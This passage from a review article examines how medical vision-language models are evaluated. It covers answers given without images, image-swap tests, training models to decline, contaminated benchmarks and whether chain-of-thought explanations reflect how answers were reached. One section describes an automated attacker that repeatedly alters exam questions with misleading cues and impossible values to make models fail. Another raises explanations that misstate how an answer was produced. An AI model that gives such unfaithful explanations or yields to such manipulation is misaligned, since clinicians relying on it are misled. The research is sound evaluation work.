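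Accuracy fell from 83.7 to 81.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a difference of one or two questions, from 82.8 to 77.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 88.0 to 79.5 percent for GPT-5-mini. It fell much further for GPT-4o, from 83.2 to 55.3 percent.

The researchers take GPT-4o's drop as the strongest sign of visual grounding, but they also report that it came largely from refusals to answer. Refusing is the right response to a blank scan, but it does not show that GPT-4o reads real scans more closely than the other models do. The size of the drop therefore partly measures how often each model guesses instead of refusing.

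Some of the correct answers were also medically reasonable. One question described a 73-year-old man with a previous melanoma and a brown, rough, growing lesion with clear margins. He had several similar lesions elsewhere. Without the photographs, GPT-4o correctly chose seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. A dermatologist given only the same description might have suspected it too. Doctors use a patient's history to judge how likely a diagnosis is before any test, so a model that does well from a detailed history is doing part of a doctor's job.

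This defence has limits. VQA-RAD questions usually include hardly any patient history to reason from. A model may also remember published exam questions, a possibility Felizzi and colleagues did not check. The image matters most when it contradicts the history, for example if this man's new lesion had been a second melanoma. A model that relies on the history would miss the melanoma, but its score would barely drop on a test where the history usually points to the right answer.

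### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested whether answers depend on the X-ray. They asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of them about whether a named finding was present. They then repeated the questions about findings with another patient's X-ray, keeping the wording the same. The new patient had the same label for the finding in one swap and the opposite label in the other. A perfect reader would keep all its correct answers after the first swap and change all of them after the second.

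The table covers six of the systems. The last two columns give the share of correct answers that changed, and all figures are percentages.

| System | Accuracy on all questions | Changed, same label | Changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 26 billion | 68.8 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 65.0 | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| MedGemma 1.5, 4 billion | 58.2 | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| MedGemma, 27 billion, text only | 55.3 | 0 | 0 |
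| LLaVA-Med, 7 billion | 47.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 4, 119 billion | 46.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed, which fits its behaviour in the pneumonia test by McLaughlin and colleagues. The text-only MedGemma received no X-rays and still beat two systems that did. It scored 91.8 percent on a subset in which the finding was always present, because it says "yes" to nearly everything.

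MedGemma 1.5 clearly uses the image, since it changed its answer more than twice as often when the label changed as when the label stayed the same. This supports the reply that a model may use an image when it has one, even if it can guess without it. But it does not use the image well. On questions that require the X-ray, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 57.4 percent, against 53.0 for the text-only MedGemma and 50 for always giving the same answer. On a separate balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, and the systems scored between 50 and 73.

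The study also shows why results from tests that remove the images can be misleading. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, MedGemma 1.5 answered "no" whenever it answered a question about a finding, so it kept all its correct "no" answers. Its accuracy without X-rays therefore depended on how many of the test's correct answers were "no", and did not show how it used the X-rays when it had them.

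To test whether the models use the right part of the X-ray, the researchers blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. MedGemma 1.5 changed 33.5 percent of its correct answers, compared with 5.6 percent when a patch of the same size covered a far corner. Two radiologists who read a smaller set with the marked area hidden changed 38.4 and 13.3 percent of theirs. A finding often leaves signs elsewhere in the chest, so the radiologists did not have to guess from the question to keep their other answers. A model that keeps its answer may also be using those signs.

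Accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how a model will behave in these experiments. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes two general vision-language models with similar accuracy, 71.3 and 68.1 percent. When they could not see the image, the first still answered 99.4 percent of the time and the second 14.2 percent.

### Looking for mirages inside the model

When a model is given an image, its output alone cannot show whether it used the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in the numbers that two general-purpose models compute before answering.

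To get examples of each kind, they labelled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it could not answer without the image. So that the topic alone would not predict the label, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs about the same image in which one wording led to a mirage-like response and the other did not. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the model's internal numbers.

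On VQA-RAD, one type of probe was right 75 percent of the time for the smaller model and 72 percent for the larger one. A classifier that used only the words of the response was right 62 and 59 percent of the time. The models' internal activations therefore contain some information about mirages that the wording does not.

Another type of probe reached 96 to 97 percent by using the difference between the model's internal numbers with and without the image. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

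Ben-Levi and colleagues think that there are two kinds of mirage. In the first, the model answers from clues in the text. In the second, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. Their evidence comes from measuring how much the question text raises the model's confidence in the right answer:

gain from text = ln(probability of the right answer given the question) − ln(its probability given only "What is the answer?")

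The average gain was positive on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but negative on VQA-RAD, where mirages were still common. If the text was not helping there, something else must have produced those answers. Rewriting a test's questions could then remove only the mirages that come from the text. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they did not alter the models' internal numbers to see whether the answers changed.

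In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) object to the labels. They argue that a model that uses an X-ray can still give the same answer without it if the text supports the same diagnosis, such as when it mentions fever and cough in a pneumonia case.

They instead started with cases that MedGemma answered correctly and confidently, then gradually blurred the images or added noise. Every question included an option to decline. At the point where confident correct answers were no more common than always giving the same answer would produce, MedGemma still chose a medical answer in 16 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of damage. Some of those answers may still have relied on what was left of the image, but a model that never declines at that point is not adjusting its responses to how much of the image is still readable.

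### Can training make a model look?

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out exactly how much a model loses under the usual training rule by ignoring the image:

extra loss = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question and image)

H is the average uncertainty that remains about the answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the image always settles which is right. Ignoring the image then raises the average loss by 0.33 nats if the question alone makes one answer 90 percent likely, and by 0.69 nats if it leaves them equally likely. Training therefore gives a model less incentive to use the image when the answer is easy to guess from the question. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so training never corrects a model for answering questions about them.

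In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tried to discourage a model from ignoring the image. They tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, on medical questions, each paired with a second image that looked similar but had a different answer in the dataset. The tuned model, called CORAL, earned 1 point for a correct answer and another half point if its answer changed when the second image replaced the first.

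The researchers tested the model on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks. They compared it with its base model and with another version of the base model, trained on medical image questions with a reward only for correct answers. "Shuffled" means they cut the image into small squares and rearranged them. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Real image | Shuffled image | Blank image | No image | Same answer after shuffling |
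|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.5 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 34.5 | 51.8 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 58.8 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 | 60.3 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 69.8 |

Training with the ordinary reward raised accuracy by 2 points with the real image and by 20 points with no image. Although the model was trained with images, it had mostly learned to answer without using them.

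The results for CORAL are mixed. Its accuracy with real images rose by 6.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5), and the share of cases it got wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14 to 6 percent. But its accuracy with no image rose by 16 points, and when the images were shuffled, it kept the same answer more often than the base model did. The advantage of a real image over a shuffled one grew from 12.8 to 16.5 points, an increase that could be chance in a sample of this size.

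The reward may explain some of this, because a model gets the half point for changing its answer even if the new answer is wrong. It can do that by detecting that the images differ, without interpreting either one. CORAL's training data also overlap with the benchmarks, as Zafar and colleagues acknowledge, so part of its accuracy gain may come from that overlap.

Ahmed and colleagues had a narrower aim and clearer success. They first taught the models to match questions with the right images. They then trained them on each question with four inputs: the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The models were trained to decline to answer when given any of the last three. The data covered ten domains, including chest X-rays and pathology. In tests of ten models, some of which were trained more than once, mirage rates on blank or wrong images fell from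 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent.

The models also refused to answer some questions about valid images. In four training runs of one model that differed only in their random starting point, the rate of these false refusals ranged from 3.5 to 25 percent. A hospital would find the upper end hard to accept. Detecting a missing or wrong image is also easier than diagnosing from the right one, so a model with a low mirage rate may still diagnose poorly.

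Ye and colleagues changed the questions instead. They first trained a model with 3 billion parameters on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a plain grey picture. When tested with real diagrams, the model improved about half as much as it does when trained with them. Most of that improvement disappeared when they removed the diagrams from the test, so the model was using the diagrams even though this training had not included them.

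They then built pairs of plots with labelled points, asking the same question about both plots in a pair, usually with different answers. A typical question asks for the horizontal position of the lowest point, which nobody can guess from the wording. After training on these pairs, a model with 7 billion parameters improved from 42.5 to 87.5 percent on new, more crowded plots. In a shorter comparison, training with grey pictures produced almost none of the gain. A medical version would need pairs of scans for which the same question has different answers, much like the opposite-label swaps that Lotfinia and colleagues used for testing.

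## Do answers hold when only the wording changes, and change when the evidence does?

A sound diagnosis should stay the same when the answer options are reshuffled and change when the scan shows a different disease. Researchers have tested medical answers in both ways and found many failures. A model may have memorised the question, be sensitive to the test's format, or fail to revise its answer when the medical facts change. Failure to revise is the most direct sign of poor clinical reasoning, but several well-known experiments cannot separate it from the effects of memory and format.

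### Microsoft's stress tests

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested six general-purpose vision-language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The figures here come from the preprint; *Nature Medicine* published a later version in June 2026.

They first removed the images from two sets of multiple-choice questions from medical journals. On 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9 to 67.6 percent. On 1,141 questions from the journal *JAMA*, it fell only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent. Clinicians who rated the two sets judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text, so the small drop there is mainly due to the questions themselves.

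The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed required the image. The text was often just "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five options, so a model without the image should score about 20 percent by guessing. The table shows GPT-5's scores on these questions, in percent, as the researchers changed the options.

| Change to the options | Without the image | With the image |
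|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| Same options in a new order | 32.0 | 70.9 |
| One distractor replaced with "Unknown" | 42.9 | 71.7 |
| Two distractors replaced with irrelevant ones | 29.2 | 73.7 |
| All four distractors replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0 | 90.9 |

With the original options and no image, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly. Guessing would get about 35 right, and the difference is too large to be luck.

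GPT-5's mirage score on these questions is 37.71 ÷ 66.28, or 57 percent. Correcting for chance lowers it:

(37.71 − 20) ÷ (66.28 − 20) = 17.71 ÷ 46.28 = 38 percent

GPT-5 therefore kept a little over a third of its above-chance accuracy when it had no image. If it guessed evenly among the five options whenever it could not otherwise produce the right answer, it answered 58 percent of the questions correctly without guessing when it had the image and 22 percent when it did not. The 22 percent needs explaining, because the clinicians had found no clues in the questions.

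Memorised answer positions explain little of GPT-5's success without the image. Reordering the options reduced its correct answers from 66 to 56, which preserved about two thirds of its lead over guessing. A model that had learned only which letter was right would have fallen to chance or below. The drop may be partly random, since reordering raised GPT-5's score with the image by eight questions, and Gu and colleagues accept that this rise could be random variation. MedGemma's answers about pneumonia show sensitivity to order more clearly.

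The wrong options matter more. The researchers replaced them one by one with options from other questions in the same set, and GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell with each replacement until it reached chance, so the original wrong options had been helping it find the right answer.

That help could have come from memory, because many of these questions are public and a particular group of five diseases could identify a question in the model's training data. It could also have come from inference about how people write exams, since question writers choose distractors that resemble the right answer. In one published example, the options were carcinoid syndrome, dermatomyositis, endocarditis, lichen planus and porphyria. Without the photograph, GPT-5 correctly chose dermatomyositis, and it did so again after the researchers moved that answer from B to E. The model could have memorised the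 question, or it could have made a good guess about which of the five diseases an examiner would illustrate. Replacing the distractors removes both clues, so it cannot show which one the model used.

With the image, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9 percent. Gu and colleagues reasonably attribute the rise to an easier task, but the result is also their best evidence that GPT-5 uses images. Without the image, its accuracy with these options was no better than guessing, so the 71-point difference must come from the image. The skill involved may be crude, because if the other four options come from unrelated questions, recognising that a picture shows skin and not bowel may be enough. In the *CrossMed* experiments, accuracy fell by half when the wrong options suited the type of image.

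The "Unknown" option gave the models a way to decline, and a doctor with no image ought to choose it. If GPT-5 never chose it, it would be guessing among four options instead of five, and its expected score would be about 42 percent. It scored 42.9 percent, so it probably almost never chose "Unknown". The prompt required the models to reply only with one of the options, which discouraged refusals but still allowed "Unknown". GPT-4o refused so often when the image was missing that it scored only 3.4 percent on the original questions.

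### Changing the image and keeping the words

To test whether answers change with the evidence, Gu and colleagues used 40 NEJM questions whose answers depended closely on the image. They kept the text the same but replaced each image with one of a disease listed among the wrong options, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8 to 47.5 percent, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7 to 41.7 percent.

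The figures only partly support the researchers' conclusion that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers and fail to revise their predictions. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question. GPT-5 was right on 83.3 percent of the originals, so if it had ignored the image, it would have scored at most 16.7 percent on the altered versions. It scored three times that, so it must have revised its answer correctly in at least a third of the trials.

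The published examples include two different errors. The first is the failure to revise that the researchers describe. GPT-5 identified endocarditis and lichen planus when images of them replaced the dermatomyositis photograph, but it answered dermatomyositis again when the replacement showed porphyria. The second error is misreading the new image. In another question, the original image showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends below the skull, and the replacement showed a cerebral aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. All five models in the example chose Paget disease, a bone disorder, instead of repeating the original answer, so they had responded to the new image but misread it. The drop in accuracy combines both errors. Counting how often the wrong answers repeated the original diagnosis would separate them.

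The replacement images may also have been harder to interpret. The researchers found them through Google Image Search and checked each one by hand, but they acknowledge that the new images vary in how clearly they show the disease. The original images were also public, so a model might have been trained on them and their answers. A good control would be to replace each original image with a new one of the same disease. If accuracy still fell, the cause would be memorization of the original images or the difficulty of the new ones, since the right answers would not have changed.

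Gu and colleagues combine their tests into a robustness score, on which newer models look more brittle even as their ordinary accuracy rises. The formula is a poor basis for that comparison. It penalises a model for doing better with the image once the distractors become irrelevant, so GPT-5's rise to 90.9 percent lowers its score. A program that answered at random would, on average, incur no penalty on any of the tests and get a perfect score. Gu and colleagues also say that performance under the stricter conditions improved from one generation of models to the next.

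### Memorised questions

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It is hard to measure because most companies do not publish their training data. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked for signs of it in the behaviour of newer models in *From Small to Large*. They tested 14 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from July 2026 and two sizes of MedGemma, on 3,076 text questions from four medical benchmarks.

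On MedQA, GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus both scored 94.7 percent, above the study's expert standard of 87 percent. For each question in three of the benchmarks, the researchers then showed the models only the answer options and asked them to write a question that tested the same knowledge. Another language model judged whether it matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8 percent of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9 percent, and the two MedGemma models on 17.9 and 15.5 percent.

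A model can reconstruct a question from memory or by inferring what four distinctive options have in common. The models that reconstructed the most questions also had the highest exam scores, which fits both explanations.

Comparing accuracy on questions a model could reconstruct with accuracy on the rest gives a rough idea of how much memory could matter. In the main comparison of 12 models, the averages were 88.4 percent and 81.0 percent. Even if memory caused the whole 7.4-point difference, it would add only about 2 points to a model's total score, because a model could reconstruct at most about a quarter of the questions. Easier questions are probably also easier to reconstruct, which would make memory's contribution even smaller.

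This estimate assumes that a model can reconstruct the questions it has memorised. But a model might recognise a full question and recall its answer without being able to produce the question from the options, in which case memory could contribute more than 2 points. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore treat reconstruction as an indirect sign of memorisation, and they don't take a failure to reconstruct a question as proof that the model had never seen it.

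The researchers also compared each company's larger model with its smaller one. Questions that only the larger model answered correctly were 6.5 points harder for it to reconstruct than the average question, so the larger models' advantage does not seem to come mainly from having memorized more of the test.

New questions are the simplest protection against contamination. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) present MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, so copies of earlier questions help a model less.

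### Taking away the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal found a much larger effect when they hid only the answer options. The 12 models had to write their own answers, which a language model compared with the answer key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. MedGemma's two versions lost the most, 40.0 points for the smaller and 37.6 for the larger.

The loss of lucky guesses accounts for about 6 points of the 31-point fall. With four options, a model that knew 76 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 82 percent.

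Some questions also can't be answered without their options. One, from an Indian entrance exam, asks for "the true statement" about a molar tooth. Others may have several reasonable answers but only one in the key. The study does not report how doctors perform on the same questions without options, so we can't conclude from the drop that the models depend on the options more than doctors do.

The remaining drop matters for clinical use, because clinicians do not have a list of four possible diagnoses to choose from. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically tuned models rely more on the options than general-purpose ones. This would fit MedGemma's training, which included medical exam questions, but the evidence comes from one family of models, and the pattern does not hold on every benchmark. On MedBullets, a set of cases written for exam preparation, the smaller MedGemma lost 28.4 points,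 close to the average, and two general-purpose models lost the most.

Hiding the answer options also widened the gap between larger and smaller models from the same company, from 10.1 to 13.4 points. A hospital that chose a smaller model based on its exam score would have underestimated this gap.

### When none of the options is right

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a smaller change, replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In their published example, the original answer was "Reassurance", meaning the patient needed no treatment. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them.

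All six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68 questions, by 9 to 38 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues asked all the models to reason step by step on both versions.

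The researchers argue that a model that reasons should keep its accuracy, because the clinical problem has not changed. A doctor who concludes that a patient needs only reassurance should notice when that option is missing. A model that compares the options and picks the most familiar one will choose one of the three wrong answers.

But the altered question requires a stricter judgement. Exam questions usually ask for the best available option, which a person can find by ranking the choices. To choose "None of the other answers", the test-taker has to decide that every alternative is unacceptable. Models may also avoid such an option for reasons unrelated to medicine, as GPT-5 apparently did with "Unknown". The researchers could test this by replacing a wrong option with the phrase in some questions. If accuracy stayed the same on those questions and fell only when the phrase was correct,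 a tendency to avoid it would be a likely cause.

The smaller drops for the two reasoning models suggest that this weakness can be reduced. But the models differ in many other ways, and a sample of 68 makes the estimates imprecise. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 3 to 19 points. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the drops may be a different size in current models.

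### An automated attacker

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) reports the largest failure rate, with 94 percent of previously correct MedQA answers failing when an AI system kept altering the questions. The team's preprint, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), explains how the system works.

The researchers first changed only the instructions. They told 16 models that more than one option could be correct, instead of the usual statement that only one was. The median score fell from 86 to 80 percent, but the scores of MedGemma, Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout fell by more than 35 percent. Medical tuning had not removed this weakness, since MedGemma shared it with its base model, Gemma 3. Models may have lost some of these marks by following the new instruction and choosing two options.

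For each model, the researchers then took 100 questions that it had answered correctly and let an attacking program change them in six ways.

| Change | What it alters | What a sound response would be |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentences added | Wording | The same answer |
| A misleading cue added, such as an appeal to authority | Wording | The same answer |
| More wrong options added | Format | The same answer |
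| Correct option replaced with "None of the options are correct" | Format | Rejecting the other options |
| Question reversed, to ask which treatment is not the best | The question | A different answer |
| A vital sign or test result made impossible | The evidence | Noticing the error |

The attacker had up to five rounds, and after each one it used the model's reply to choose another change or combination of changes. The most resilient model, o4-mini, failed on 69 percent of the questions. The average failure rate was 86.7 percent for proprietary models and 98 percent for open ones.

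These figures measure how often an attacker can eventually cause an error, which is much higher than the share of altered questions a model gets wrong. Suppose a model errs on 43 percent of altered questions and each error is independent. After five attempts per question, it will have failed at least once on 94 percent of the questions. With an error rate of 10 percent, it would have failed on 41 percent. The real attacker learned from earlier replies, so the attempts were not independent, but the example shows why 94 percent is not an estimate of how often a patient would get a wrong answer.

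The total also combines changes to format and wording with changes to the medical problem. Reversing the question caused the most failures of any single method, with an average failure rate of 60 percent. Pan and colleagues treat this as a sign of superficial pattern matching, though they concede that such questions are unlikely in a clinic. But when a question asks for the best of four treatments, its reversed form can have three right answers, so a model could fail because it is unclear how many answers to give.

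Irrelevant details are a better test of stability, because real patients often mention them. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from the researchers' institute, gives the example of a patient with a minor rash who anxiously mentions that their father recently had a heart attack. The heart attack doesn't make the rash more dangerous, so the advice should stay the same.

The researchers also tested the six best models on 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench. Doctors had written marking criteria for each case, such as referring the patient to an emergency department. The attacker picked a criterion that the model had met and tried to make the model fail it by adding irrelevant details, misleading cues or impossible values. This worked more than 70 percent of the time. The weakness therefore extends beyond multiple-choice exams, although this rate too depends on an attacker that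 knows the marking criteria and targets one of them.

MedGemma ranked higher on HealthBench than on MedQA, while GPT-4o ranked much lower. Pan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that developers have tuned models to MedQA. The two tests also require different skills, since MedQA is multiple choice and HealthBench requires written advice, so some reordering would be likely even without such tuning.

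### How far a new fact should shift a judgement

Medical educators have a test, called a script concordance test, of whether people revise their opinions sensibly. The test-taker reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, receives one new finding, and rates how it affects that possibility on a five-point scale from much less likely to much more likely. *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability* traces the method to illness scripts, which are doctors' stored descriptions of typical patients.

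If the proposed diagnosis is pneumonia, an X-ray showing clear lungs should lower the rating, while the fact that the patient works in a bank should leave it in the middle. The same test can therefore measure whether a model responds to relevant evidence and whether its answers stay stable when the added detail is irrelevant.

*Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that answers are scored by their agreement with a panel of experts, so there is no single correct rating. Under the usual scheme, the panel's most popular rating earns full credit and the others earn credit in proportion to how many experts chose them. If six of ten experts choose "less likely" and three choose "much less likely", the first rating earns 1 point and the second half a point.

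McCoy and colleagues used this method on language models in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes a public benchmark of 750 questions from ten international datasets. PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that nine of those datasets had not been public before. The models are therefore less likely to have memorised their questions than those in MedQA.

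AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that the models often scored below senior residents, who are doctors near the end of their specialist training. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports that the models did better than medical students. By then, the models had usually outperformed doctors on exam questions, so a lack of knowledge alone is unlikely to explain why they scored below senior residents.

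Advanced models overestimate the importance of trivial details and fail to update their conclusions when information about the patient changes, according to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*. McCoy blames overconfidence, which was made worse by some of the tuning that makes models more helpful. These are failures of both stability and responsiveness. Reordered options and familiar distractors can't explain them, because every item uses the same five-point scale.

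The scoring may also explain part of the gap. A model loses credit if it changes its rating in the right direction but by more than the panel did. Doctors tend to revise their opinions too little, so a model that followed Bayes's theorem exactly could lose points. This would not explain points lost for giving weight to a trivial detail, which should barely change the rating.

Researchers could rely less on expert panels by using findings whose likelihood ratios are known from studies of patients. They could ask a model for the probability of a disease before and after each finding, then compare the change with the change Bayes's theorem requires. This would distinguish a model that revises too much from one that barely revises.

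## Do step-by-step explanations show clinical reasoning?

A chain of thought often reads like a doctor's notes, and it could be useful in three ways. Writing it could lead the model to a better answer. The steps could be medically sound, so that a doctor can check them. They could also be faithful, meaning they state what produced the answer. A chain of thought can be useful in one of these ways without the others. For example, a model may answer "pneumonia" because of the words "fever" and "cough" but write that it based the answer on the white patch on the X-ray.

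### Ten models in a Johannesburg hospital

The strongest case for reasoning comes from *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, April 2026), which tested ten general-purpose models on data from real patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Each model received the doctors' notes, vital signs, laboratory results, scans and radiologists' reports, then gave a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and its clinical reasoning.

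Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 of the cases and agreed on a reference diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had chosen 139 of these cases largely at random and the other 161 because the models and the ward doctors disagreed most on them. The specialists could not grade thousands of outputs, so a jury of three language models scored each one from 1 to 5 for diagnosis, alternatives, reasoning and patient safety.

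GPT-5.1 did best, averaging 3.36 for diagnosis and 3.49 for reasoning. The ward doctors' diagnoses averaged 2.72, and their notes rarely included any reasoning to score.

Bassett and colleagues report 3,033 case-model pairs, although the case counts they list for the ten models add up to 2,734. Across these pairs, the diagnosis and reasoning scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by 3 points or more. They conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". They also write that a real answer to whether the models reason like physicians is beyond the scope of their work.

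This correlation rules out a model that often gets the diagnosis right but writes generic or irrelevant explanations, but a pattern matcher that knows a lot of medicine could still produce it. If such a model recognised a stroke from a familiar combination of symptoms and then wrote the textbook reasons for a stroke, its diagnosis and explanation would both score high. If it wrongly chose a brain tumour and defended that, both would score low. The correlation would be just as strong if the models had written every explanation after choosing the answer.

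The grading probably strengthened the correlation too, because the same three jurors gave both scores, and a juror who thinks a diagnosis is wrong may mark down the argument for it. The jurors did not have the patient's record, so they could not check whether the findings in an explanation were real.

It is also unclear what the jurors compared the reasoning with. According to the paper's methods section, they had no access to the specialists' reasoning, but the scoring table defines the reasoning score as the match with that reasoning. Without access, they could judge an explanation by little except whether it led to the reference diagnosis. If they did have access, they were comparing each explanation with an argument for the reference diagnosis, which an argument for a different disease could hardly match.

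The jury's diagnosis scores agreed more closely with its own reasoning scores (0.85) than with the specialists' diagnosis scores on a sample of the same kind of output (0.68). We would expect this if one overall impression influenced both of the jury's scores. A second panel of specialists agreed with the first at only 0.40 on diagnosis, so human graders were no more consistent.

Specialists can grade a model's reasoning generously, as one published example shows. A patient had collapsed with weakness on the right side and difficulty speaking. The specialists reasoned that the CT scan showed no bleeding, so a blocked artery was the most likely cause. The model wrote only that the CT images "would help rule out haemorrhage", without stating whether they had. The specialists gave its reasoning 5 out of 5, although it omitted the finding that distinguishes a stroke caused by a blocked artery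 from one caused by bleeding.

An accident in the study provides better evidence that the models used the patients' data. The researchers first supplied the radiologists' reports as images too small to read. When they reran seven of the models with readable reports, six scored higher, by up to 0.37 points on the combined scale. Those six were therefore using patient data, but the data was a radiologist's written interpretation of the scan.

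Using doctors as graders removes the worry about AI jurors. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an early version of the emergency-department study by Brodeur and colleagues, physicians graded five experiments, including one on how well the model presented its diagnostic reasoning. The paper concludes that the model's reasoning was superhuman. The physicians' grades are good evidence that the written reasoning was sound, but a doctor cannot tell from reading an explanation whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

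### When writing out the steps lowers accuracy

Asking for step-by-step reasoning often helps models on exam questions, and prompting methods such as Medprompt rely on it. The result is different for clinical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 language models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did every task twice, once answering directly and once reasoning step by step first.

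Reasoning before answering lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 lost 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6, while weaker models tended to lose more. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. Scores still fell when the researchers retested four models with the prompts reworded in four ways.

The loss grew with the length of the reasoning. For GPT-4o, it rose from about 5 percent on the cases with the shortest reasoning to about 15 percent on those with the longest. Harder cases tend to produce longer reasoning, but difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the increase, because direct answers to the same cases got worse much more slowly. The loss was smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the patient's note. Wrong answers more often followed reasoning full of numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory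 tests. A plausible explanation is that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to misread a value and build on the mistake.

Many of these tasks, such as finding every drug and its dose in a note or assigning a standard code to a diagnosis, require little inference. Some of the scores also depend on exact structure or wording, which a model may get wrong after several paragraphs of discussion. So although Wu and colleagues show that a model can become less accurate while its answers appear more thoughtful, their results do not show that reasoning is useless for a difficult diagnosis.

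### Scoring the steps against experts' steps

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, present MedThink-Bench, a test of whether a model's written steps are medically sound. It has 500 text questions from ten public datasets, chosen because they need several steps of reasoning. Two physicians wrote out the steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then checks whether each of the experts' steps is present in the explanation:

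reasoning score = expert steps found in the explanation ÷ all expert steps

In one question, a man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever and a cough, and an X-ray shows a new white patch in his lung. The task is to name the microbe that is the most likely cause. The experts listed three steps: the fever and blood count suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests pneumonia caught in hospital, and the most common cause in such patients is *Staphylococcus aureus*. Llama 3.3 included the first two steps but chose a different bacterium. It scored 2 out of 3 for reasoning, although it missed the step that decides the answer.

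Llama also described the man's white cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, although it is within the normal range. The formula does not penalize false statements, so this error did not lower Llama's score. A long explanation that mentions many possibilities can therefore score well.

The score tracks experts' own ratings, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.87 depending on the model. When the judge did not have the experts' steps, the correlation was at most 0.27. This is another reason to be cautious about AI juries that grade reasoning without a detailed reference.

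A high reasoning score did not always come with high accuracy. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma had the highest reasoning score of the twelve models, 76.9 percent, but answered only 38.4 percent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2 percent. MedGemma may have known the background to many questions but been unable to reach the right answer. It could also have lost marks for its format, because a program extracted the final answers and required an exact match. The lower reasoning score for o3 may be partly because OpenAI hides most of the model's reasoning from users, leaving fewer steps to find.

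In the Johannesburg study, by contrast, reasoning and diagnosis scores were closely linked. The strength of that link depends heavily on how the graders define good reasoning, so it cannot show how the models reached their answers.

### Did the steps produce the answer?

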